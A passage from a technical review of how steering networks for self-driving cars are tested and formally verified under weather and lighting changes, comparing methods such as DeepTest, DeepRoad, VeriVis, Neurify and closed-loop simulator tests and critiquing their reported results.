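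| λ | Limit for Chauffeur if 0.06 is MSE / RMSE (25° scale) | Simple | Rain | Fog | Guided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° / 1.5° | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 3 | 10.6° / 2.6° | 2,414 | 1,483 | 5,452 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 13.7° / 3.4° | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 10 | 19.4° / 4.7° | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 | 3,464 |

As the allowed angle roughly triples from the first row to the last, violations from simple changes fall from more than 23,000 to three, but fog violations fall by only about two thirds. Most failures under simple changes were therefore fairly small, while many fog failures were far beyond any reasonable limit. The total number of violations means little by itself because it depends on a multiplier that Tian and colleagues chose without linking it to lane width or speed.

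They then looked through the 6,339 violations and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. The share was higher for simple changes (27 of 330, about 8%) than for fog (34 of 4,448, about 0.8%). They describe this check as subjective and approximate. They did not look for missed errors among the images that satisfied the relation.

### Which network failed on what

The networks failed in very different conditions. Rambo produced 4,112 of the 4,448 fog violations, and Chauffeur produced 650 of the 741 rain violations. Brightness caused 97 violations in Chauffeur, 32 in Epoch and 15 in Rambo.

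The way each network prepares its images may explain some of this. Rambo works on the differences between consecutive frames, so brightening every frame by the same amount has no effect on its input, which fits its low brightness count. Fog reduces contrast, which shrinks those differences.

Chauffeur's 97 brightness violations are more surprising. In ARiSE-Lab's code, Chauffeur first equalises the brightness of each image, and the result depends only on which pixels are brighter than which. Adding the same amount to every pixel should therefore make no difference until pixels reach the maximum of 255. After an addition of 100, every pixel that started above 155 has the same value, so a white line on sunlit concrete can vanish. This loss of detail probably caused many of the violations, though some may be errors Chauffeur already made on the original images.

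Tian and colleagues also tried to repair Epoch. They retrained it on its original data plus a random 66% of the foggy and rainy images, then tested it on the remaining 34%. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and from 0.10 to 0.09 on clear images. Random splitting probably inflates these results, as it probably inflated the accuracy of DeepXplore's networks. One sign is that the retrained network did better in artificial rain than on the same road in clear weather, having trained on rainy and foggy versions of that recording but not on the clear one.

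### DeepRoad's generated weather

*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) objected that DeepTest's weather looks artificial. Its fog resembles a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and its rain consists of lines drawn over a sharp picture, although a wet camera usually produces blurred pictures. A network that fails on such an image may therefore be failing because the image is unrealistic. Simple filters also cannot produce snow, because snow changes the road and the trees in different ways.

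DeepRoad makes its weather with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. One generates images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The version that Zhang and colleagues used, called UNIT, learns to translate between two collections of pictures, such as sunny roads and snowy roads, without needing the same road in both. It does this in three steps:

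1. An encoder compresses a sunny image into a list of numbers meant to describe the scene apart from the weather.
2. A generator for snowy scenes turns those numbers into a picture.
3. During training, UNIT also translates the picture back and penalises any difference from the original, which discourages it from moving the road or removing a tree.

The snow came from 1,000 frames of one YouTube video and the rain from 1,000 frames of another, so the snow represents only what one camera filmed on one drive. Zhang and colleagues judged the results by eye and found them hard to tell from real footage.

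DeepRoad uses the steering stability relation defined earlier, counting an output as inconsistent if it changes by more than ε between the original image and the generated one. DeepRoad tested Chauffeur and two other contest entries, Autumn and Rwightman, with four values of ε.

| Network and weather | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, snow | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
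| Autumn, rain | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur, snow | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Chauffeur, rain | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman, snow | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rwightman, rain | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The two Udacity recordings contain 20,826 frames. If the test used all of them, Autumn's steering moved by more than 10 degrees on 56% of the snowy images and Rwightman's on 1.6%. Autumn and Chauffeur had both beaten Rwightman in the contest, so accuracy on sunny recordings did not predict stability in bad weather.

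Autumn's rain count is the same at every limit, so whenever its output moved by more than 10 degrees, it moved by more than 40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it keeps no memory of earlier frames. Another possible cause is that DeepRoad generates every frame separately, so raindrops and textures can flicker between frames. Autumn first calculates optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the image between frames, and this calculation would count the flicker as motion. Real rain also changes from frame to frame, while the road surface under it stays the same.

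These degrees probably refer to the steering wheel. *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives DeepRoad's steering range as 180 degrees each way. At a steering ratio of 15 to 1, DeepRoad's limits of 10 to 40 degrees are about 0.7 to 2.7 degrees at the tyres. A 10-degree error lasting one second at 72 km/h would move the car almost 0.9 metres sideways, slightly more than the 0.8 metres it has to spare. DeepRoad's tightest limit is therefore about right for that speed, but its loosest would let the car drift into the next lane.

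Making the rain more realistic changed the number of violations far less than changing the network did. Deng and colleagues added rain to 942 images from A2D2, another driving dataset, in three ways: with a simple filter as in DeepTest, with DeepRoad's method, and with a newer generator. These produced 501, 541 and 546 violations respectively for a network called VGG16, and none, one and two for a network called Resnet101.

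### Fog designed to mislead

DeepRoad generates typical weather and counts the failures, whereas Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, trained a generator to produce fog that makes a steering network fail. They started from CycleGAN, which translates between two sets of images much as UNIT does, and gave it sunny driving images and photographs of real fog taken around Zurich. They used a driving dataset other than Udacity's because many Udacity images have blank bright spots or hazy patches.

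They then added a term to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = (1 − α) · L_CycleGAN + α · (θ − |f(T(x)) − f(x)|)

The first part of the generator's training loss rewards convincing fog. The second part gets smaller as the steering moves further from its original value, so the generator learns to make fog that changes the steering a lot. The weight α was 0.2, and θ, the target minimum change, was 0.5 radians at the steering wheel.

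θ cannot work as intended in the formula as printed. Training depends on the slope of L, and θ is a constant that does not change the slope, so every value of θ should give the same result. But Machiraju and Balasubramanian report that θ = 0 ruined the images and θ = 0.5 did not. Either their program stops rewarding movement beyond θ, a step missing from the printed formula, or the runs differed by chance.

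The misleading fog changed how both networks steered. For AutoPilot, an improved version of NVIDIA's design, the steering angle in this fog differed from the angle in ordinary CycleGAN fog by 1.09 radians on average, or about 62 degrees at the steering wheel and 4 degrees at the tyres. For the second network, from Comma AI, the average difference was 0.76 radians. The differences varied widely, with standard deviations almost as large as the averages.

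Whether such fog could occur on a road is less clear. Ten people compared the pictures with the Zurich photographs, and about 48% found the fog real enough. Machiraju and Balasubramanian define an acceptable change as one after which a person would still give the same answer to the task, which for driving means steering the same way. But they asked their participants how real the fog looked, not which way they would steer.

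Training on the generated fog cut the average steering deviation from 1.81 to 0.17 radians for AutoPilot and from 1.88 to 0.20 radians for Comma AI. The retrained networks were tested on the same kind of fog they were trained on, which had been generated to mislead the original networks. A generator trained against the retrained networks might well produce another kind of fog that misleads them.

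### When the same steering is wrong

A violation is only an error if the relation is right for that image, and it may be wrong for DeepTest's shifted images. A picture shifted sideways looks much like one taken from a car that has moved within its lane, and the right response is to steer back, as NVIDIA trained DAVE-2 to do. DeepTest's relation requires steering close to the original, so it could flag a network for steering correctly. Shifts, rotations, scaling and shear account for 102 of the 330 simple violations.

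The relation suits weather changes better, as long as the road remains visible and the network controls only the steering. A careful driver in fog or at night holds the same line at a lower speed. Tian and colleagues write that their method should extend to braking and acceleration, but it would be wrong to require those outputs to stay close to the original.

Deng and colleagues built RMT, a tool that accepts other kinds of rule. A tester writes a sentence such as "if the driving time changes into night, then the ego-vehicle should slow down", where the ego-vehicle is the car under test. RMT turns the sentence into a relation, generates the images and checks the outputs. The researchers trained networks of three designs, including Epoch's, to predict steering or speed.

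Two rules required the steering to stay nearly the same, one after removing the lane lines and one after replacing buildings with trees. Epoch never broke the first and broke the second on 1.5% of images. The night rule requires a lower speed, and Epoch failed it on 93% of images, compared with 29% for VGG16 and 24% for Resnet101. Deng and colleagues suggest that Epoch's simple design makes its predictions conservative. Such a network can pass stability tests, as the program that always steers straight does, but fail tests that require its output to change.

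A model satisfies the night rule if its speed drops at all. When the rule required a drop of at least 30%, violations rose to 99% for Epoch, 92% for VGG16 and 62% for Resnet101. Neither version sets a safe speed, which depends on how far the headlights reach.

To check whether violations were real errors, Deng and colleagues recruited 64 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and excluded those with less than a year of driving experience. The raters saw 345 image pairs with VGG16's predictions and scored, from 1 to 7, how real the image looked and how reasonable the prediction was. They found the night images fairly realistic, with an average score above 5.

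The raters' scores for the predictions do not support the paper's conclusion that people saw the violations as likely errors. For most rules, the median score for a flagged prediction was 6, close to "pretty reasonable". Only the tree and night rules scored lower, with averages of about 4 and 5, and even a 5 leans towards reasonable. The sample contained few violations of the other rules, and agreement between raters was weak, at 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is limited evidence against the rules, but it shows that a prediction can break a rule without drivers recognising it as a mistake. The scores do not show whether a broken rule or a recognised mistake would lead to a crash.

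### Does neuron coverage find these failures?

DeepTest uses neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate, to choose which image changes to combine. The search applies randomly chosen changes to an image and keeps the result if it activates a neuron that no earlier image had activated. It then tries those successful changes first next time, and returns the new image to the queue for further changes.

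Starting from 100 images, the search raised coverage from 46% to 88% in the image-reading part of Chauffeur and from 25% to 51% in Epoch. It kept 1,339 images across the three networks, and DeepTest reports 820 guided violations. This apparently high rate is weak evidence that increasing coverage helps find errors. The search can combine rotations and shifts until the original steering angle no longer applies, and the ε filter did not remove such images. Tian and colleagues also did not compare the violations with those from random combinations of the same length.

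DeepTest's main argument for coverage is a correlation between the share of neurons that an image activates and the steering angle the network outputs. The correlation was −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch. All three are statistically significant, which is easy with thousands of images, but the first two are close to zero. Even Epoch's high value only means that more neurons are active when it steers one way than the other, and none of the three values relates coverage to errors.

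Rambo is a counterexample. The largest of its three parts, with more than 13,000 neurons, reached 97% coverage on the 100 unaltered images, and the search added only one percentage point. Judged by coverage, this part needed little more testing even before fog was added, yet Rambo then produced more than 4,000 fog violations.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a reward for coverage to existing methods for generating misleading inputs. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs, and more bias towards particular outputs. Similarly, rewarding coverage reduced the number of disagreements in DeepXplore's own trial on handwritten digits.

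## VeriVis and later proofs: checking every brightness level in a range

DeepTest tried ten brightness settings on each image, so a network could pass at all ten and still fail at a setting in between. To show that no failure exists, a tester has to cover every setting in the range. This is feasible for brightness because an ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Brightening adds the same amount to every value, and after rounding, a shift of 20.3 produces the same image as a shift of 20. Shifts from −50 to 50 therefore produce at most 101 distinct images. If a network's steering stays within the limit on all of them, no brightness shift in that range can break the limit for that photograph.

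DeepXplore's developers based a tool called VeriVis on this argument. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes the tool and reports tests of it on image classifiers and steering networks.

### Trying every distinct image

VeriVis checks steering stability for one image at a time, at every strength of a change within a stated range. Pei and colleagues let the steering change by at most 0.1, which is 2.5 degrees if a label of 1 means 25 degrees at the front wheels. VeriVis checks only whether a network is what they call "locally safe", meaning that it stays within this limit for a given image. A "globally safe" network would do so for every possible image.

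For changes other than brightness, VeriVis first works out which strengths of the change produce a new picture. A contrast change multiplies every pixel value by a factor, and the rounded result changes only when the factor passes certain fractions, so at most 32,512 factors between 0.5 and 2 need checking. Rotation moves a pixel to a new place only when its path crosses the halfway line between two grid positions. For images of 192 by 256 pixels, rotations of up to 2 degrees either way give at most 106,722 cases to check.

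The tool covers twelve changes, including blur, shifts and a patch that blocks part of the view. The researchers applied eleven of them to four steering networks, leaving out mirror images as unrealistic for driving. The networks were Rambo, from the Udacity contest, and three variants of DAVE-2. The paper gives the average number of violations over ten Udacity images. Dividing by the largest possible number of distinct images gives these approximate shares:

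| Network | Brightness, −100 to 100 | Contrast, ×0.5 to ×2 | Blocked patch, any position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 45% | 37% | 0.2% |
| DAVE-orig | 18% | 35% | 40% |
| DAVE-norminit | 40% | 57% | 8% |
| DAVE-dropout | 28% | 18% | 29% |

The blocked-patch comparison is uneven because Rambo, which looks almost immune to the patch, had a smaller share of its image blocked. The number of positions implies a patch 21 pixels wide and high for all four networks, which covers 4.4% of the DAVE networks' images but only 0.9% of Rambo's larger ones.

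Rambo also has the highest brightness share, although it had the fewest brightness violations in DeepTest. This may be because VeriVis darkens images as well as brightening them. VeriVis may also have altered only the newest frame. Rambo works on the differences between frames, so the change in light would then appear in its input as if it were motion.

The paper's abstract reports that VeriVis could rule out violations for 31.7% of test images on average. That figure comes from MobileNet, an image classifier, under two kinds of thickening and thinning, one kind of smoothing, and mirroring, so it does not apply to steering or to changes in brightness.

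When Pei and colleagues plotted which brightness shifts caused errors in MobileNet, they found no obvious pattern. This matters for driving because a network can pass at both ends of a brightness range and fail inside it. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many brightness violations as a gradient search like DeepXplore's. The comparison is skewed in VeriVis's favour, because a gradient search tries only the values along its path and one failure is enough to expose a fault. However, a gradient search that finds no violations does not prove that there are none.

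VeriVis doesn't need a network's weights, and its running time depends mostly on the number of images to try. For Rambo, a laptop with a graphics processor took 1.6 seconds per photograph for brightness, 75 seconds for contrast and about ten minutes for shear. Combining changes multiplies the number of images. Testing every pair of brightness and contrast settings would require 6.5 million images, or about four hours per photograph at the speed of the contrast test. Adding the 2-degree rotations would take about fifty years. Trying every possible tree shadow also quickly becomes impossible, because shadows vary in position, width, darkness and edge sharpness.

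### Enclosing a continuous range

Bound propagation covers a whole range of inputs at once instead of checking a list of images. It calculates the range of values each layer can produce, ending with an interval that must contain the steering output. If that interval lies within the limit, every input in the range is safe. Unlike VeriVis, bound propagation requires access to the network's weights.

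Most of the networks tested this way are built from ReLU neurons. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A toy steering network with two pixels and two such neurons is small enough to check by hand:

f = 0.5 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose the pixels are 0.8 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The neurons output 0.4 and 0.2, so f = 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. Now suppose a change in light adds the same amount s to both pixels, where s is any value between −0.1 and 0.1.

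1. The difference x₁ − x₂ stays at 0.4, because the shift cancels.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 becomes 0.2 + 2s, which lies between 0 and 0.4.
3. The output is 0.2 − 0.2 · (0.2 + 2s), or 0.16 − 0.4s, which lies between 0.12 and 0.20.

The steering stays within 0.04 of its original value (1 degree on the 25-degree scale) for every s in the range, including values that no test would try.

If each pixel can instead change independently by up to 0.1, x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between 0 and 0.4. Combining the extremes of these ranges puts the output between 0.02 and 0.30, so the steering changes by at most 0.14, or 3.5 degrees.

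Part of that increase is an artefact of the calculation. The first neuron reaches 0.6 only when the pixels are 0.9 and 0.3, which puts the second neuron at 0.2, but the calculation assumes it is at 0. The largest change that separate pixels can actually cause is 0.10. The rest of the increase is real but irrelevant to lighting, because it comes from images in which one pixel brightens while its neighbour darkens. With a limit of 0.05, the network can be proved stable under a change of light, but not by a method that lets the pixels vary separately.

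A light change should therefore enter the calculation as one unknown number. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) does this by adding a layer in front of the network. The layer takes the strength of the change as its input and produces the altered image, so an existing verifier can treat the layer and the network as one slightly longer network. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) uses a single added neuron for brightness, connected to every pixel with a weight of 1. Contrast is harder to handle because it multiplies two quantities and most verifiers handle only sums, so either the image or the contrast has to stay fixed while the other varies.

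A further difficulty arises when a range makes a neuron switch between off and on. If s in the toy network may run from −0.2 to 0.2, the second neuron's input z = 0.2 + 2s runs from −0.2 to 0.6, and ReLU bends at zero. Verifiers enclose the bend between two straight lines. For an input between l and u, with l negative and u positive, one choice is

u · z / (u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

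These lines put the toy network's output between 0.08 and 0.23, while the true range is 0.08 to 0.20. Splitting the range of s at −0.1, where the neuron switches on, removes the bend from both halves and gives the exact answer. But each split replaces one problem with two, and a network with thousands of switching neurons can need far too many splits.

The calculated interval may be too wide but is never too narrow, so an interval inside the limit proves that the property holds. The property may still hold if the interval crosses the limit, because the calculation may have been too rough.

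### Ten photographs and a DAVE network

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) applied bound propagation to a steering network modelled on DAVE-2, with 10,276 ReLU neurons and 30,000 input values. Its tool, Neurify, starts with straight-line bounds like those above. If they are too loose, it splits the neurons that most affect the output and passes the resulting cases to a solver. When the solver returns a possible failing image, Neurify runs the real network on it to check whether it really fails.

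Wang and colleagues picked ten random Udacity images and allowed an hour for each check. The network had to keep its steering within 30 degrees of the original.

| Change | Images proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shift for every pixel, up to 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Same shift, up to 70 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Same shift, up to 100 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Contrast factor from 1 down to 0.99 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
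| Contrast factor from 1 down to 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Contrast factor from 1 up to 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Each pixel separately, up to 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Each pixel separately, up to 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The rows for a change of up to 10 show the same pattern as the toy network. Neurify proved all ten images safe when every pixel changed together, but found a failure on all ten when pixels could change separately. Someone who checked only separate pixel changes would have rejected a network that is stable under small changes in brightness.

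Thirty degrees is a very loose limit. If it refers to the front wheels, it exceeds the 25 degrees that a label of 1 is supposed to mean, and a car with that much steering error would leave its lane almost at once. If it refers to the steering wheel, it is about 2 degrees at the tyres, which is tolerable for a second at 36 km/h but not at 72 km/h. A proof that the steering stays within this limit is therefore weak, but exceeding the limit is a serious failure. On seven of the ten images, some brightness shift of up to 100 moved the steering by at least 30 degrees.

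For brightness alone, bound propagation was also the slower method. Shifting brightness by whole numbers up to 100 either way gives at most 201 images, and VeriVis can check them all in a couple of seconds, leaving no case undecided. Neurify's proofs also cover fractional shifts, but an ordinary eight-bit image cannot represent them. Bound propagation is worth using when there are too many distinct images to check one by one.

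### What a proof about one photograph leaves out

These proofs cover only the photographs that the testers picked. If ten randomly chosen images all pass, up to 26% of the images in the whole recording could still fail, at 95% confidence. The Udacity test recording is less than five minutes of sunny driving, so even a proof for each of its 5,614 images would leave out most roads.

The guarantee covers only the light changes that the formula describes, so a proof for brightness doesn't cover shadows. Proving stability under shadows requires a formula for shadows, and that proof applies to real shadows only as far as the formula models them accurately.

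Steering can be provably stable and still wrong. Suppose the correct output for the toy network's image is 0.30. The proof that the network's steering stays between 0.12 and 0.20 remains valid, but it also shows that the error is at least 0.10 at every brightness level in the range.

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) try to check steering on more than a fixed list of photographs. They train a network to compress images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, into a few numbers (eight in one version) and to rebuild each image from them. Each set of numbers is a point, and nearby points represent similar scenes. A region of points can represent, say, left turns, including ones the simulator never recorded. A verifier can then check whether the steering network turns left for every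 image the first network can generate from that region. For robustness, they add images with motion blur or brightness shifts of up to 0.2 (on a scale where 1 is white).

This property requires a turn in the right direction, so it can expose an output that was wrong from the start. However, in one part of their paper, Parameshwaran and Wang sort images by the network's own output. A scene that the network steers the wrong way would then go into the wrong group and pass. Their proof also applies to rebuilt images, not the originals. They assume that steering on the two stays close, with a target difference of about 1%.

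### From clear air to fog in one number

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, replace the brightness formula with pairs of simulated images. At each position along a road in CARLA, they capture the view in clear conditions and again in fog, at night or with a low sun. A strength s then blends the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

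The verifier again has only one unknown number, but the change can now include headlights and terrain shadow, which a brightness shift can't produce. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard equation for fog. It reproduced the CARLA simulator's images fairly well, but the network's output changed far more with the equation's fog than with the simulator's. They left out rain because CARLA draws it partly at random.

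A proof over all blends still does not cover all densities of fog, because the blended images do not model light fog. Fog dims distant objects more than near ones. If full fog leaves a distant lane marking with 1% of its contrast, fog of half the density leaves it with 10%, whereas the half-and-half blend leaves it with about 50%.

Their steering limit, unlike DeepTest's, is based on the width of the lane. A car 2.16 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.67 metres on each side. The car drives at a constant 20 mph (about 32 km/h). Using the same drift formula as before, and assuming that a steering error lasts 1.85 seconds, they get a limit of 0.84 degrees at the front wheels. They chose 1.85 seconds to match the laps on which cars began to leave the lane on a highway, then used the same value for an urban arterial.

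Each road has two networks, one trained on clear images only and the other on all four conditions. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. The verifier splits the strength range into 16 pieces at every position, bounds the steering change in each piece, and averages over the whole lap. A network passes if no choice of strengths can push that average past 0.84 degrees. On the arterial, the average covers 133 positions, and one check takes a few minutes on a graphics processor, about as long as running the driving test in the simulator.

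The study has twelve cases, excluding the clear condition, where there is nothing to prove. In each case, the car drove three laps with the condition at full strength.

| Road and network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on clear | Stayed in lane, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, trained on all four | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved |
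| Arterial, trained on clear | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, trained on all four | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, proved |

Every network with a proof stayed in its lane. On the arterial with a low sun, one of them drifted as far as 2.19 feet from the lane centre, which was exactly the available margin. The proof limits only how far the low sun moves the steering, and this network was already up to 1.30 feet off centre in clear conditions.

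In the two arterial cases where the car stayed in its lane but there was no proof that it would, no single strength applied at every position puts the average over the limit. The average crosses the limit only if the strength changes between positions in the worst possible way. Real fog is patchy and street lamps are spaced out, so the strength does vary somewhat, but it is unlikely to vary in a pattern that always pushes the steering in the same direction.

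A check at full strength alone would have missed two failures of the network trained on clear images, one in fog and one in low sun on the arterial. At full strength, the average steering change was 0.69 times the limit in fog and 0.37 times the limit in low sun. The worst values were 1.01 times the limit in fog, at a strength of 0.41, and 1.87 times the limit in low sun, at a strength of 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases.

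That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The car left its lane on every lap in both cases, but it drove those laps at full strength, where the average was within the limit, so the network's behaviour at a strength of 0.41 cannot explain the failures. Nobody has yet tested the car at intermediate strengths. The averaging is a more likely explanation. If the steering change were fifty times the limit at two neighbouring positions, the car would leave the road there, but those positions would add only 0.75 of the limit to an average over 133 positions. Ghalan and colleagues also tried judging each network by its single worst image, but that rejected networks that drive well. The verdict based on the average still matched the driving in ten of the twelve cases, but the proof guarantees only the average steering change, not that the car stays in its lane.

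### Proofs that include the car's motion

A proof of crash avoidance has to follow the car from one step to the next, and every step produces a new image. Researchers replace the camera with a second neural network that generates the camera's view from any position, so the verifier can treat camera, controller and car as one system. According to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), two earlier teams used this method to verify a small steering problem in which an aircraft keeps itself on a runway using 8-by-16-pixel images from a wing camera.

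Akinwande and colleagues themselves work on a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. Their image-drawing network takes the distance and speed, plus a few numbers for lighting and weather, each with a fixed range. The verifier divides the starting conditions, up to 60 metres and 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. For each cell it repeats these steps:

1. Bound every image that the drawing network can produce from the cell in any allowed light and weather.
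2. Bound the distance estimates and braking commands that follow from those images.
3. Bound the distances and speeds the car can have a twentieth of a second later, and start again from there.

The bounds loosen at every step, so the verifier also works backwards from the collision to find which states could lead to it. With an older drawing network for greyscale images, it proved 6,536 cells safe and found crashes in the other 3,464, using 1,043 hours of graphics-processor time. With the new network for colour images, it proved 4,677 safe, found crashes in 3,498 and could not settle the other 1,825 after 550 hours. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels.

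Most of the crashes would happen with any controller. At the strongest braking in the model, 7.93 m/s², a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 57 metres to stop. About 32% of the starting conditions leave too little room to stop, and the verifier found a crash in roughly 35% of cells.

The model allows the light to change completely between steps, which makes the proof stricter than reality requires. The weaker point is the drawing network, which replaces the camera. Its colour images score 0.82 for similarity to simulator images it had not trained on, where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee links the network to the camera, and they have not tried it on real camera images.

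For lane keeping, the 2025 work gives weaker guarantees. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) also uses a drawing network, and trains the controller to be easier to verify. In lane following, its controllers had considerably stronger safety properties than earlier ones, both in simulation and on a physical vehicle. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) measures how often perception errs in bright light and in the dark, using a separate dataset for each instead of drawn images, and calculates the probability that the whole system stays safe. This method works with cameras and networks of any complexity, but covering dusk would require another dataset.

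## Steering error on recorded images compared with crashes in a simulator

Proofs that account for the car's motion still work only for very small images and simple tasks. For larger networks, engineers run closed-loop tests in a simulator, which take far longer than tests on recorded images but show whether the car leaves its lane. Running both kinds of test on the same network shows how well the results on recorded images predict those in the simulator. Ul Haq and colleagues did this in 2019 with Autumn and Chauffeur, two networks from the Udacity contest. Their 2021 extension, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, added a third network, Komanda.

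### One network, two kinds of test

Autumn and Chauffeur use only a cropped part of each image, while Komanda uses the whole frame. Chauffeur and Komanda both read a sequence of images. On the Udacity test recording, the average absolute steering error was 0.034 for Autumn, 0.055 for Chauffeur and 0.039 for Komanda on the label scale, or about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.0 degrees if a label of 1 means 25 degrees.

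The researchers first checked whether the networks respond to simulated images as they do to real ones. They generated 100 sunny drives in PreScan, a commercial simulator, and matched 92 of them to stretches of the Udacity recording with similar steering. The average errors on the simulated and real drives were within 0.1 of each other in 95.6% of pairs for Autumn and 96.7% for Komanda, but only 66.3% for Chauffeur. In all the other Chauffeur pairs, the error was larger on the simulated images. The 0.1 tolerance is generous, since it is two to three times the networks' average error on the real recording.

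The main comparison used 90 generated scenarios that varied the road, weather, buildings and traffic. A network passed the recorded-image test if its average steering error on images from a correctly steered drive stayed below 0.1. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car itself and passed if it kept the car within about one metre of the lane centre.

| Network | Passed both | Passed on images, failed when driving | Failed on images, passed when driving | Failed both |
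|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In nearly every disagreement, the model passed the recorded-image test but failed in the simulator. The two exceptions were close to the pass limits of both tests, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the car had stayed in its lane only because the road was short.

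Across the three networks combined, passing the test on recorded images was weak evidence that the car would stay on course. The car strayed too far in 77% of the drives where the network had passed, compared with 83% of all drives. Failing the test was more informative, because the car then strayed too far in 97% of drives.

The error limit probably contributed to this. Ul Haq and colleagues calculated that an error of 2.5 degrees would carry a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct for a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course. But if the front tyres stay turned by 2.5 degrees, the car follows a curve, and the drift formula used earlier gives about 4.1 metres. Keeping the drift to one metre would require a limit of about 0.6 degrees, or 0.024 on the label scale. They report that many disagreements remain when they halve the limit to 0.05, but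 0.05 is still about twice the limit the formula gives.

A unit mismatch could explain part of the very high failure rate. The unit of Udacity's steering labels is uncertain, but if they are steering-wheel angles in radians, and the simulator treated an output of 1 as 25 degrees at the tyres, every command turned the wheels more than six times too far.

The 90 scenarios included rain, snow and fog, whereas the Udacity test recording is sunny. Because the roads and traffic changed along with the weather, the totals can't show how many failures the weather caused. The researchers also used more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation to look for conditions under which testing on recorded images would be enough. No rule predicted agreement between the recorded-image and simulator tests with more than 71% accuracy. The most reliable rule predicted that the tests would disagree when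 Autumn drove on curved roads, as they did in about 95% of those drives.

### Why small errors add up and large ones can vanish

When a network steers the car, a small error shifts the camera's next view slightly to one side. If training included few such views, the next error is likely to be larger. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the difference between the two tests as structural, because recorded images test a system in situations that an expert reached, while a simulator tests it in situations that it reached itself.

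Two networks can have the same steering error on recorded images from a centred car but drive differently. In a simplified example, each network steers half a degree too far right at the tyres on a straight road, but steers back to the left by k degrees for every metre the car is off centre. The car settles where the two cancel out, 0.5 / k metres off centre. With k = 1, it settles half a metre off centre and stays in its lane. With k = 0.25, it would settle two metres off centre, well outside the lane. NVIDIA's shifted training views, described earlier, were meant to teach DAVE-2 to steer back towards the centre in this way.

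A brief steering error can do less harm than a lasting one, even when it is ten times as large. At 30 km/h, an error of 10 degrees on a single frame leaves the car drifting sideways at about 0.23 metres per second until later frames correct it. An error of 1 degree that lasts two seconds moves the car 0.9 metres sideways. DeepTest's limit can be read as 3.4 degrees, though this is only one possible reading. A test that applied that limit to each image separately would flag the first error but pass every frame of the second.

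Ul Haq and colleagues averaged the steering error over each drive, so they could hardly have observed brief errors correcting themselves. In a drive of 100 frames, a 10-degree error in one frame adds only 0.1 degrees to the average.

For systems that output a planned path, how well a test on recorded data predicts driving quality depends on what the test measures. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight driving systems' scores on recorded data with their scores in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The distance between the planned path and the human driver's path did not predict driving quality (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). A score based on the planned path's collisions, road edges and progress, without reference to the human driver's path, predicted it well (0.90), though the two rankings still differed for some systems. With only eight systems,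 both correlations are imprecise. Distance from one driver's path is a doubtful measure anyway, because it penalises a system for passing a parked car in a different but equally safe way.

### The frames before a failure

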